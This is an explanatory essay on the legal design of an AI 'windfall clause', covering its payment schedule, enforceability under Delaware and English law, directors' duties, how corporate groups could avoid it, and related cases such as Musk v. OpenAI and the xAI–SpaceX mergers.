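# Making a Windfall Clause Work Across Borders: Enforcement, Jurisdiction and Competition Between AI Developers

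## What a windfall clause is and who would be party to it

A windfall clause is a commitment by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away a set share of its profits if those profits ever become enormous. The company makes the commitment early, while such profits are still improbable, and makes it legally binding so that someone can sue if it doesn't pay. The clause responds to a worry that if AI systems come to do most of the work that people now do for pay, a few firms could take in a large part of the world's income and have no obligation to share it beyond ordinary taxes.

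A windfall clause has to define "enormous" profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the report on which later work mostly builds, uses an indicative threshold of annual profit equal to 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. GWP is now somewhat above $100 trillion, so the threshold is above $1 trillion in profit a year. A shorter conference paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), instead defined a windfall as profit so large that only "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs" in AI could bring it within a company's reach. An oil company might in principle cross the 1% threshold without any AI, which would meet the first definition but not the second. The number is better for a contract because a court can compare a profit figure with GWP far more easily than it can decide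 whether a breakthrough was fundamental.

### The parties

The signatory is the developer that makes the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues say that a nation, a university or a group of researchers could sign, but they focus on private corporations, which lead AI development and whose directors' duties to shareholders might prevent them from signing.

The other party is the recipient, the body that has a right to the money and can go to court for it. The 2020 report calls the recipient the "distributor" because its job is to pass the money on. John Bridge, a lawyer who later studied the clause under several countries' laws, calls the two parties the "Developer" and the "Counterparty".

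A windfall clause is worth little without a recipient that can enforce it. Humanity as a whole cannot sign a contract or hire a lawyer. If millions of people each held a tiny claim, none of them would have much reason to pay for a lawsuit against what might by then be the richest firm in the world, but a single body holding the whole claim would. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three such bodies in an appendix. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* develops a version of one of them, a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity and which would pay a basic income, starting with the poorest.

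### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom closed his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with what he called the common good principle, that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The *Windfall Clause* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, credits the book with first proposing the clause. A group at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began turning the principle into a contract around 2018. Presenting the work in 2019, O'Keefe described a commitment that would in theory bind the firms that signed it, "not just an agreement in principle or a nice gesture".

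The full report followed in 2020. Its legal analysis concentrates on Delaware, where a large share of major American corporations are incorporated, and adds a short look at China that it calls preliminary. In *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, Bridge planned posts on seven other jurisdictions: England, India, Israel, Canada, Singapore, the British Virgin Islands and Ireland. He picked places where developers might build transformative AI or have their corporate home, and places whose law often governs international agreements. All seven are common-law jurisdictions, whose legal tradition comes from England. Bridge left out France and Germany because he had no training in civil law, the other major family of legal systems, and he invited others to fill that gap. He shelved the project in 2023 because he needed the time for other research.

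### How much a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues call the schedule that sets how much a company owes on a year's profit the "windfall function". Their function works like an income tax with brackets, except that the brackets are shares of gross world product (GWP) instead of dollar amounts. A fixed dollar threshold would become outdated as the economy grew, because a trillion dollars of profit would no longer be extraordinary in a world economy ten times larger. Profit here means income before income tax, consolidated across the whole corporate group.

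| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit within this band | Total owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% of GWP |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% of GWP |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% of GWP |

Take a signatory whose profit equals 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes 1%, which comes to 0.009% of GWP. On the remaining 1% it owes 20%, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of the firm's profit. For any profit *p* between 1% and 10% of GWP, the sum owed, in percent of GWP, is

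0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1).

The share of profit the firm gives away therefore rises gradually from 0.9% at the bottom of this band to about 18% at the top.

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD forecasts a gross world product of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm would pay nothing on its first $268 billion of profit, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion that year.

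When *The Windfall Clause* was published, Saudi Aramco, the state oil firm, was the only company whose estimated profits reached even the 1% band. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of GWP. At today's level of world output, a firm enters the 1% band with a little over $100 billion of pre-tax profit, which is within reach of the largest technology companies. The effective trigger is the 20% band, where substantial payments fall due, and *The Windfall Clause* found no firm in history that would have entered it.

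Below that level, a firm with $200 billion of profit in a world economy of $110 trillion would owe 1% of the last $90 billion, or $900 million. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives roughly 1% of its profits to charity, so these early payments would not transform anyone's budget. O'Keefe and colleagues want them because a firm that has paid for several years will find it hard to tell a court that it never meant the promise to be binding. They also want the recipient to set up its procedures while the stakes are low, when the two sides are more likely to argue about what works than about how to divide the money.

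The authors concede that early payments may deter some signatories. Their argument also works only if the firm spends some years in the 1% band, and they think profits are unlikely to jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. That is surely right for ordinary companies, but it is a less safe assumption for a windfall, which on the 2019 definition follows a fundamental breakthrough. A developer that went from losses to a trillion dollars of profit in two or three years would have almost no record of payment.

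The total owed must also rise smoothly with profit. Suppose the contract required a tenth of *all* profit once profit reached 1% of GWP. A firm earning 0.99% of GWP would keep all of it, while a firm earning 1.01% would keep about 0.91% and would have done better to earn less. Its managers could easily reduce profit, for instance by buying equipment they did not need. Under the bracket schedule, the higher rate applies only to profit above the threshold, and the signatory keeps at least half of each further dollar at every level of profit, so it never gains by earning less.

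A company that signs the clause can still reduce what it owes by booking profits in a sister company that hasn't signed. The incentive grows when profits pass 1% of gross world product, where the marginal rate jumps from 1% to 20%, and no choice of brackets removes it. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as a drafting problem, and they offer the schedule as a whole only as a proof of concept. One variant they list ties the trigger to the company's stock-market value. Managers would find that harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but the company could have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

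### Four things it resembles

A tax applies to every firm within a state's reach and mainly benefits that state's own citizens, whereas a windfall clause binds only those who sign it and can send money anywhere. A cap on investors' returns, such as the limit of one hundred times their stake that OpenAI once set for its first-round investors, restricts what each investor may take out. The clause is instead based on the whole firm's profit and does not cap anyone's gains. A founder's personal giving pledge covers the founder's own shares and does not oblige the company to pay anything. A government shareholding makes the public a part-owner at any level of profit, while the basic clause gives the recipient a claim to money but no stake in the firm. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,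 has discussed public equity, a looser form of government shareholding, with American lawmakers.

### Whether any developer has signed

As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. In 2019 O'Keefe could report only informal pitches at "a few places", with generally positive reactions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper on the race to build advanced AI, still refers to the clause as a suggestion from the 2020 report. It also describes the clause as a treaty mechanism, which is misleading because no state has to agree to anything. A firm could conceivably have signed in secret, but that would be odd, because a secret promise wouldn't attract the public goodwill that is one of a firm's main reasons to make it.

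Signing a windfall clause would also have cost the newer developers nothing so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the securities filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026).

So far, the leading developers have offered stock. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in the business worth about $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone, according to a company release quoted by TelecomTalk. Nolan (2025) reported that the Foundation had also committed $25 billion to health and to helping society withstand the disruption AI may cause.

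Anthropic followed a year later with *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, with a further 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. By late November the first 5% was worth about $74 billion, based on figures in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Anthropic's seven cofounders have also pledged 80% of their equity, which Canelakes puts at $112 billion at the initial public offering price. The prospectus describes those pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force.

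These sums are very large, and Anthropic's fund partly resembles a windfall clause because the public share can grow with the company. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and its board may decline to add to it, so no independent recipient has a right to the next 2%. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

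OpenAI's arrangement comes closer. The Foundation is a separate legal body that is entitled to more shares if a stated event occurs. However, that event is a rise in OpenAI's valuation and does not depend on the firm's share of world output. The Foundation also controls the company that would owe it the shares, so it is not the outside creditor that O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

### What an international version has to settle

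A large AI developer is usually a group of companies in several countries. The parent may sign in Delaware while an Irish subsidiary collects the revenue and a third company owns the model, so the parties must first settle which companies the promise binds and whether it covers affiliates that never signed. They must also agree on how to measure profit, because accounting rules leave room for choice. Other claimants will want the same money, above all the tax authorities of every country where the firm does business. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a clause could release the firm if its combined burden of tax and giving passed some reasonable limit, but they did not say what that limit should be.

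A developer might also breach the clause by refusing to pay. Bridge was worried enough about what a court could do in that case to write a separate post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. Even a good remedy needs a court that can impose it. When someone asked in 2019 how such a powerful company could be held to its word, O'Keefe proposed setting up the clause in a country with a sound legal system and enough police to plausibly enforce it, but said he did not expect the project to resolve the problem. A judgment from such a country is of limited use if the company keeps its assets elsewhere.

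O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could earn a firm goodwill among customers, help it recruit researchers who care how their employer behaves, and lower its risk of hostile regulation or expropriation. A board has to weigh those benefits against the possibility that a rival in another country doesn't sign, keeps all of its profit and uses the extra money to get ahead.

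## Whether the pledge is legally binding and whether directors may sign it

A board that wants to sign a windfall clause has two separate legal problems. The promise must create a legal duty to pay, or the recipient will have no grounds to sue if the company doesn't pay. The directors must also have the authority to promise that much of the company's money, or shareholders may sue them and try to stop the payments.

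Different countries' laws may determine whether the pledge is binding and whether the directors may sign it. The parties to a contract can choose its governing law, which a court uses to interpret the contract and decide whether it is binding. The law of the place where the company is incorporated determines what its directors may do. Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* makes the same distinction and assumes, for simplicity, that a developer would choose its home law for the contract as well. But a Delaware company could make its promise under English law, and a judge would still apply Delaware law to decide whether its directors had done wrong.

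### Making a promise to give enforceable

Common-law courts do not normally enforce a promise to make a gift, because they require consideration, something the other side gives in return. The simplest way to make a windfall clause binding is therefore to have the recipient promise something back. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could publicize the signatory's generosity or set up the programs that will spend the money. The return promise can be worth far less than the windfall, because courts rarely ask whether a bargain was a good one, though American judges may disregard a token that is obviously a pretense. Setting up programs is the safer choice, since Bridge advises against obliging the recipient to promote the signatory because loud publicity could cause trouble under British competition law.

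American law also has a fallback, called promissory estoppel, for promises with no consideration behind them. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow although it is not a statute, sets out the rule in section 90. A promise binds if the person making it should expect others to act on it, they do act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. For a charitable subscription (a promise to donate to charity), section 90 doesn't require proof that anyone acted. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five annual installments, pays two of them and dies. The estate owes the rest because the university carried on with its fund-raising campaign.

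Courts in California and New York are stricter and still require that the charity or someone else did something because of the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up the recipient, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough. That is plausible once the recipient has staff and an office, but less so in the first months, when it may have done nothing but accept the promise.

Section 90 has a second weakness, which matters more for sums of this size. It lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". A recipient that had spent $5 million preparing for a windfall might recover closer to $5 million than to the hundreds of billions it expected. Promissory estoppel is worth having as a backup, but relying on it alone would be a large risk for a recipient.

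This fallback is not available in England, where courts recognize promissory estoppel only as a defense. If a landlord promises to accept half the rent and the tenant relies on that, the landlord may be unable to claim the other half, but the tenant cannot use the doctrine to claim money that the landlord merely promised to give. In the leading case, *Combe v Combe* (1951), a husband promised his wife £100 a year when they divorced and never paid. She sued and lost because she had given nothing in return for the promise. Lord Justice Denning explained that consideration was "too firmly fixed to be overthrown by a side-wind": if reliance alone could support a claim, hardly any promise would need consideration. Section 90 allows claims based on reliance alone for a limited class of promises, whereas English judges have allowed them mainly for promises about land.

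An older English case, *Re Hudson* (1885), is nearly the reverse of the university example. A man promised £20,000 to a church body in five yearly installments, paid three and died, and the court held that his estate owed nothing more. O'Keefe and colleagues want signatories to make small early payments as evidence that they meant to be bound. Such payments may help in a dispute about intention, but in England, as in *Re Hudson*, they can't supply missing consideration.

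English law offers a deed instead. A deed is a document that states that it is a deed and that the company signs with set formalities, such as a director's signature before a witness. It binds without consideration and gives the recipient twelve years to sue after a breach, compared with six for an ordinary contract. Bridge recommends using a deed, consideration or both, and describes the combination as helpful redundancy. Another reason to use both is that English courts will award damages on a deed to someone who gave nothing for it, but will not order the company to do what it promised (specific performance).

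### The argument for Delaware directors

Even if the pledge is binding, directors could be wrong to sign it. The argument that they are allowed to sign starts with Delaware's corporation statute, which gives every company the power to make gifts for "charitable, scientific or educational purposes". Directors must use that power, like any other, in the interests of the corporation.

The next premise is that courts will seldom second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges defer to decisions that directors make on good information, in good faith and without a personal interest. The benefit to the company can be as vague as goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court struck down a corporate gift. The rule would probably not protect a manager who draws a salary from the charity, though courts have not objected to managers who sit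 on a charity's board or steer gifts toward causes they like. A founder who expects to be a paid officer of the recipient should abstain from the vote.

Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size. As a guide they use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of a year's taxable income. The only Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on a gift possibly above that level is *Sullivan v. Hammer*, in which shareholders of Occidental Petroleum objected to its funding of a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The Chancery Court, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, did not choose between the figures. It called the gift "within the range of reasonableness", and the state's Supreme Court agreed. The case is weak support for a windfall clause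 because the opinion was unpublished and the judge was approving a settlement. He had to decide whether the compromise was fair, not whether the gift would have survived a trial.

Under the windfall function's illustrative schedule, a firm owes more than 10% of its profit once that profit passes about 1.9% of GWP, and more than 17% once it passes about 6.4%. The hypothetical firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 would owe 9.8%, just within the guide even if a court judged the gift on the day of payment. This comparison is rough because profit before tax differs from taxable income. The guide also doesn't work for a developer that is losing money, because 10% of its taxable income would be zero.

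O'Keefe and colleagues argue mainly from the premise that a court must judge the clause by what it was expected to cost when the directors signed it, and they do not rely on the percentages. The business judgment rule exists partly to protect directors from hindsight, because directors liable for every failed gamble would stop taking risks that shareholders want. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Earlier that year investors had valued the whole company at $100 million. The options were probably a reasonable grant at the time, although the final sum would have been absurd as pay for 2005.

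The comparison with stock options supports the point about timing, but it also makes the clause look better than it is. Options pay someone whose work can raise the share price, so when they turn out to be expensive, the company has also received more in return. A windfall clause brings goodwill mostly in the early years, and that goodwill may not be larger if the payments are.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

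O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost for a firm that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060. If it succeeds, it pays $488.12 billion a year forever. If it fails, it pays nothing. They discount at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, by multiplying each future payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. In billions of 2010 dollars, the cost if the windfall arrives is

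488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + …) = 488.12 × 0.9⁴¹ ÷ 0.1 ≈ 64.9.

One percent of that is $649 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave about $414 million that year, in the same dollars.

The calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year. Discounting at 10% ordinarily means dividing by 1.1, which reduces future costs slightly less. This correction raises the cost to about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's gifts instead of 1.6 times. The argument still holds, because Gilead gave its money in a single year, while the $1.08 billion is the entire present cost of a promise that never ends, and a large technology company could commit that much without alarming its shareholders.

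The result depends far more on the assumption that the windfall is unlikely and four decades away. The illustrative table below keeps the payment at $488 billion a year and changes only the probability of the windfall and the number of years until it arrives.

| Chance of a windfall | Years to first payment | Cost today, multiplying by 0.9 | Cost today, dividing by 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion | $1.08 billion |
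| 10% | 41 | $6.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% | 5 | $28.8 billion | $33.3 billion |
| 10% | 5 | $288 billion | $333 billion |

With a 10% chance and a five-year wait, the cost by the original method is about $288 billion, 444 times the first estimate. The shorter wait multiplies the cost by 44, and the higher chance multiplies it by ten.

No board could call $288 billion trivial, but a much more valuable company would be giving it up. By the same method, a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from the fifth year onward is worth nearly $3 trillion today, and the clause takes just under a tenth of the value whatever the odds. The directors would have difficulty saying what the company gets for the money. Easier recruitment and a better reputation might justify a cost of $1 billion, but they are unlikely to be worth hundreds of billions. The political benefit could plausibly grow with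 the cost, because a firm on the verge of taking several percent of the world's income has much more to fear from expropriation or a punitive tax than a firm with a 1% chance in 2060. A visible promise to share might reduce that danger.

The business judgment rule doesn't require directors to prove that they got a good price, so a late signing could still survive in court. But the directors could no longer argue that the promise costs almost nothing, and they would have to defend a very large gift with a prediction about politics. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause becomes harder to sign as a windfall starts to look likely, which is why they call the project time-sensitive.

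### Directors outside Delaware, and public benefit corporations

Bridge sees no problem with directors' duties in England. English directors must act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for its shareholders, and by statute they must also consider the company's reputation and its effect on the community. Because the test depends on what the directors honestly believed, it gives them about as much discretion as the business judgment rule. Bridge thinks that limits on the size or nature of donations might cause some difficulty, but that the parties can avoid it by keeping the recipient out of politics.

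English law may matter little for Google DeepMind, the best-known British developer, because Alphabet wholly owns it. There are no outside shareholders to complain, and Alphabet's consent would remove most of the risk to DeepMind's directors. But Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, and its own board would have to justify giving that consent, so the Delaware argument applies again.

O'Keefe and colleagues also looked at Chinese law, though they warn that none of them is an expert in it. They rely on Article 5 of the Company Law, which told companies to "bear social responsibilities" when they wrote, before a revision that took effect in July 2024. Courts treated the article as an aspiration and did not enforce it, but the state encourages corporate giving with tax deductions, and some local governments give donors points toward a certificate of social responsibility. A Chinese board is therefore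 unlikely to get into trouble merely for being generous. But a recipient, perhaps a foreign one, might still be unable to make a Chinese company pay, and official encouragement to give at home may not extend to sending a large part of the profits abroad.

Many large Chinese technology groups, including Alibaba and Tencent, have their listed parent company in the Cayman Islands, a jurisdiction that neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor Bridge examined. Cayman courts build on English common law, so the English rules on consideration and deeds are the natural starting point for deciding whether the pledge is binding. Cayman directors must act in good faith in the company's interests. Cayman law has no close counterpart to the English list of community interests, so directors would do well to record how the pledge benefits the company itself.

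The directors of an ordinary corporation have to justify a gift as good for the company in the end. But Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, and the directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. If that benefit is to make AI go well for humanity, a windfall clause serves it directly. The directors could then defend the promise without showing that the goodwill would repay the cost, although they would still have to give shareholders' interests some weight.

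Public benefit corporation status does not make the promise binding, and a company with that status that never signed a clause would owe a would-be recipient nothing. Under Delaware's statute, members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balancing duty.

### Whether a shareholder could stop payment later

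If a company signs the pledge properly and earns a windfall twenty years later, a shareholder might ask a court to forbid the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think the suit would fail in Delaware, for two separate reasons.

To get an injunction, a court order forbidding an act, the shareholder would have to win on the merits, show a harm that money could not repair, and persuade the judge that the injunction would do less harm than it prevented. Money can ordinarily repair a loss of profits, but Delaware courts seem to treat any threatened breach of directors' duties as irreparable. If making the payments were a breach, the decision would therefore depend on whether the injunction would do less harm than it prevented.

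O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the recipient would win at that point, because courts are very reluctant to cancel an innocent outsider's contract rights. When shareholders of El Paso, a pipeline company, challenged its agreement to merge with Kinder Morgan, the judge thought that they would probably prove their case and would suffer irreparable harm. He still refused to rewrite the agreement, because Kinder Morgan had never consented to the terms the shareholders wanted. In *Arnold v. Society for Savings Bancorp*, directors had misled shareholders about a merger, but the court would not undo it at the expense of an innocent buyer.

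In the *Revlon* takeover case, the Chancery Court did override a contract. Revlon's directors had promised a friendly bidder an option on valuable assets and a fee if the deal failed. The bidder was not an innocent outsider, because it had joined the directors in trying to shut out a rival. A recipient that the founders had set up and staffed with their allies might resemble that bidder more than Kinder Morgan.

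This part of the argument has a gap, because the buyers in these cases had bargained and were paying for their rights. One of the decisions also draws on an old rule that protects people who buy from a disloyal trustee without knowing of the disloyalty. Courts have usually given less protection to someone who merely received a gift, so a recipient that gave real consideration would be safer against shareholders as well as against the company.

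The other reason is that Delaware courts generally give shareholders three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties, starting from the wrongful act, even if the shareholders didn't know about it. Later payments don't restart the three years. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter that the company had signed in 1986. He argued that the wrong continued for as long as the company kept paying, but the court replied that payments under a valid contract were "legal obligations, not wrongs". On that reasoning, a windfall clause becomes very hard to challenge three years after signing, long before any windfall is likely. Courts can depart from the limit in unusual cases, and a dispute over trillions of dollars may well qualify. Rewriting the clause just before a windfall would also be a new decision, which shareholders could challenge and a court would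 judge by the odds of a windfall at that time.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that their argument could imply that directors may lawfully sign a clause but could not lawfully carry it out later. They think Delaware courts would avoid this odd result by treating the payments as proper if the original decision to sign was proper. That seems right, since otherwise no company could make a credible long-term promise, but no court has ruled on a promise of this kind.

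### *Musk v. OpenAI*

A case that ended in May 2026 tested who may hold an AI developer to a charitable promise, and for how long. Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, mostly while it was purely a nonprofit, and sued in 2024 over its turn to profit-making. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires whoever holds the property to use it for a stated charitable purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he said he gave the money on the terms that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that its work be open source.

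Musk sued OpenAI as a donor, whereas under a windfall clause the company would be the donor and the recipient would sue. The case is still relevant because Musk had no signed agreement setting out his terms and had to base his claim on emails and OpenAI's founding documents. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as finding the emails "highly suggestive" but the existence of a trust "a toss-up". According to Fortune (2025), she wrote that the balance would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if there had been a trust. The request therefore failed because it was unclear whether there was an enforceable promise, which a signed contract would have settled.

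The judge more readily accepted that Musk could sue. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces her reasoning from January 2026. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed suits by people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, and later courts allowed suits by donors. One donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA and sued when the university hired nobody qualified to fill it. Musk could sue on the same basis, even though much of his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries.

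Members of the general public still cannot sue, because the court in 1964 wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. If a signatory stopped paying, the people the money was meant to help probably could not sue, which is one more reason to give a single recipient its own contract right. If a clause set terms on how the recipient must use the money, the donor rule might also let the signatory sue the recipient in California for ignoring them.

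Musk lost his suit against OpenAI because he missed a three-year deadline for filing it. Nine jurors reached that finding after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed with it, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" (Michigan Public, 2026), and dismissed the case. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

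Musk had argued that the time limit for suing should run only from when he discovered the misconduct. *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, in The Next Web, notes that no juror accepted this. He had filed in August 2024, so the many events before August 2021 were a problem for him. The order records that Altman sent him draft terms for a for-profit company in August 2018, that OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, and that Musk himself wrote in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". It also records no sign that Altman had told him of the transfer of "substantially all" the nonprofit's intellectual property to the new company. A donor may therefore have to sue on what he knows, even if he doesn't have the full story.

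Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Short deadlines therefore protect a windfall clause from shareholders who object late, but they could also defeat a recipient that waits too long to sue. A recipient has reasons to wait, since it will probably be on friendly terms with the signatory and reluctant to sue over a small missed payment or a puzzling reorganization years before any windfall. The parties can reduce this risk when they draft the contract. Delaware normally allows three years to sue for breach of contract, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can agree on a period of up to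 twenty years. An English deed gives twelve years without any special wording. A duty to notify the recipient of major reorganizations would also help it learn of a breach while it can still sue.

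## Which companies in a group the pledge covers

Even a valid pledge that the directors were entitled to sign binds only the company that signed it. It does not bind that company's affiliates, meaning its parent, its subsidiaries and its sister companies (other companies with the same parent). The law treats each company as a separate person, even when one owns all the shares in another. The House of Lords settled this for England in *Salomon v Salomon & Co* (1897), and the US Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) that a parent is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiaries' acts.

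Courts will ignore the separation between a company and its owner when the company is a sham. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his land, changed his mind and transferred it to a company he had bought for the purpose. An English judge ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. But an affiliate with its own staff and customers is not a sham, and a large AI developer may have dozens of such affiliates.

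### What a group gains by dividing its profits

Because the windfall function's rates rise with profit, less is owed on the same total profit when unconnected firms share it. A signatory with a profit of 2% of GWP owes 0.209% of GWP. Two unconnected firms that earn 1% each owe 0.009% each, or 0.018% together, which is about 91% less. The table below shows the effect in a world economy of $110 trillion.

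| Who earns the 2% of GWP | Owed, as a share of GWP | Owed in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One signatory | 0.209% | $230 billion |
| Two signatories, 1% each | 0.018% | $20 billion |
| A signatory and a non-signatory, 1% each | 0.009% | $10 billion |
| Twenty signatories, 0.1% each | nothing | nothing |

The lower bill makes sense for independent firms, because their profits go to different owners. But a group that split its profit between two companies would pay just as little, even though the same shareholders would receive all of it.

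### Counting the whole group's profit

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that signatories report their earnings on a consolidated statement, which adds up the results of a parent and its subsidiaries as if they were one company. A subsidiary's profit then counts wherever in the world it arises, and moving profit between subsidiaries does not change the total. American accounting rules have required parents to include their majority-owned subsidiaries in these statements since 1987.

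The company at the top of the group has to sign, however, because a parent's consolidated accounts include its subsidiaries, while a subsidiary's accounts leave out its parent and sister companies. If Google DeepMind's British company signed alone, the clause would miss nearly all of Alphabet's profit. The profit it did count would depend on the prices Alphabet sets for sales between its own companies, because the British company has earned its revenue mainly by selling research to the rest of the group.

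The parent's signature solves the measurement problem, but the money may still be in a subsidiary that owes the recipient nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues point to the guarantees that lenders use, in which a parent guarantees its subsidiary's debts, a subsidiary guarantees its parent's, or sister companies guarantee each other's. They warn that guarantees from subsidiaries and sisters are harder to enforce, because those companies don't control the debtor. Alternatively, the affiliates could sign the clause themselves. Bridge thought from a preliminary look that this would work in all seven of the jurisdictions he had picked. Because groups form new subsidiaries, the parent would also have to promise that each one will sign soon after it is formed.

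If two signatories each own half of a joint venture that earns 2% of GWP, and neither controls it, each will normally report only its half of the profit. Together they would owe 0.018% of GWP, the same as the unconnected firms in the table. The venture should therefore sign the pledge itself, and its owners should get a credit so that nobody pays twice on the same profit.

### xAI, X and SpaceX

The company at the top of a group can change quickly, as it has among Elon Musk's companies. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the AI developer xAI acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. If xAI had signed a windfall clause in 2024, the clause would now bind xAI but not its parent, SpaceX, which could build its next models in a new subsidiary that the clause would not cover. SpaceX is also a Texas corporation,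 so the Delaware cases on directors' duties would not directly govern its board.

An affiliate clause could have dealt with this by covering every company "under common control" with the signatory. SpaceX uses those words for both deals in its filing, and it expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share offering. A recipient could easily have proved the connection.

xAI could not have bound SpaceX merely by including it in a definition. At most, xAI alone could have promised a payment based on SpaceX's profit as well as its own. No sensible board would agree to that, because the company would owe a share of money it had no way of getting. A more acceptable version would count a sister company's profit only if it came from technology or staff that the signatory had transferred.

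Profit can also move between sister companies without any reorganization. Before the SpaceX merger, XAI Holdings, which owned both the AI business and X, got much of its revenue from Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Whoever set the prices in those deals could decide which company made the profit.

Including the parent can reduce the recipient's payment, because consolidation adds up losses as well as profits. SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion that year, as Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports, which was more than the rest of the group earned. In a windfall, losses in the other businesses could instead offset AI profits. If the AI business earned 2%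 of GWP and the other businesses lost 0.5%, the group would owe 0.109% of GWP instead of 0.209%. A drafter could limit this by excluding losses from businesses the group bought after signing.

### Moving the technology or adding a new parent

*England & Wales & Windfalls* describes how a signatory could assign its models to a separate company owned by its own shareholders, then license them back at a very high price. This would reduce the signatory's profit to zero while the same people collected the windfall. An affiliate clause based on common control can cover the arrangement if a founder controls both companies, but not if thousands of investors own the shares and nobody controls either company. The two firms would then be legally unrelated, even though they had identical shareholders on the first day.

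O'Keefe and colleagues think that such a transfer could be a fraudulent conveyance, a transfer that cheats creditors. Under the model act that many American states have adopted, a creditor can challenge a transfer made with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud", and a transfer to an affiliate is one sign of that intent. Even without bad intent, a creditor can challenge a transfer if the company got too little in return and was left unable to pay its debts. Both rules work best against a late transfer. If a company transfers an unproven model for a fair price five years before the windfall, it has not received too little, and a creditor would struggle to prove that the directors had bad intent.

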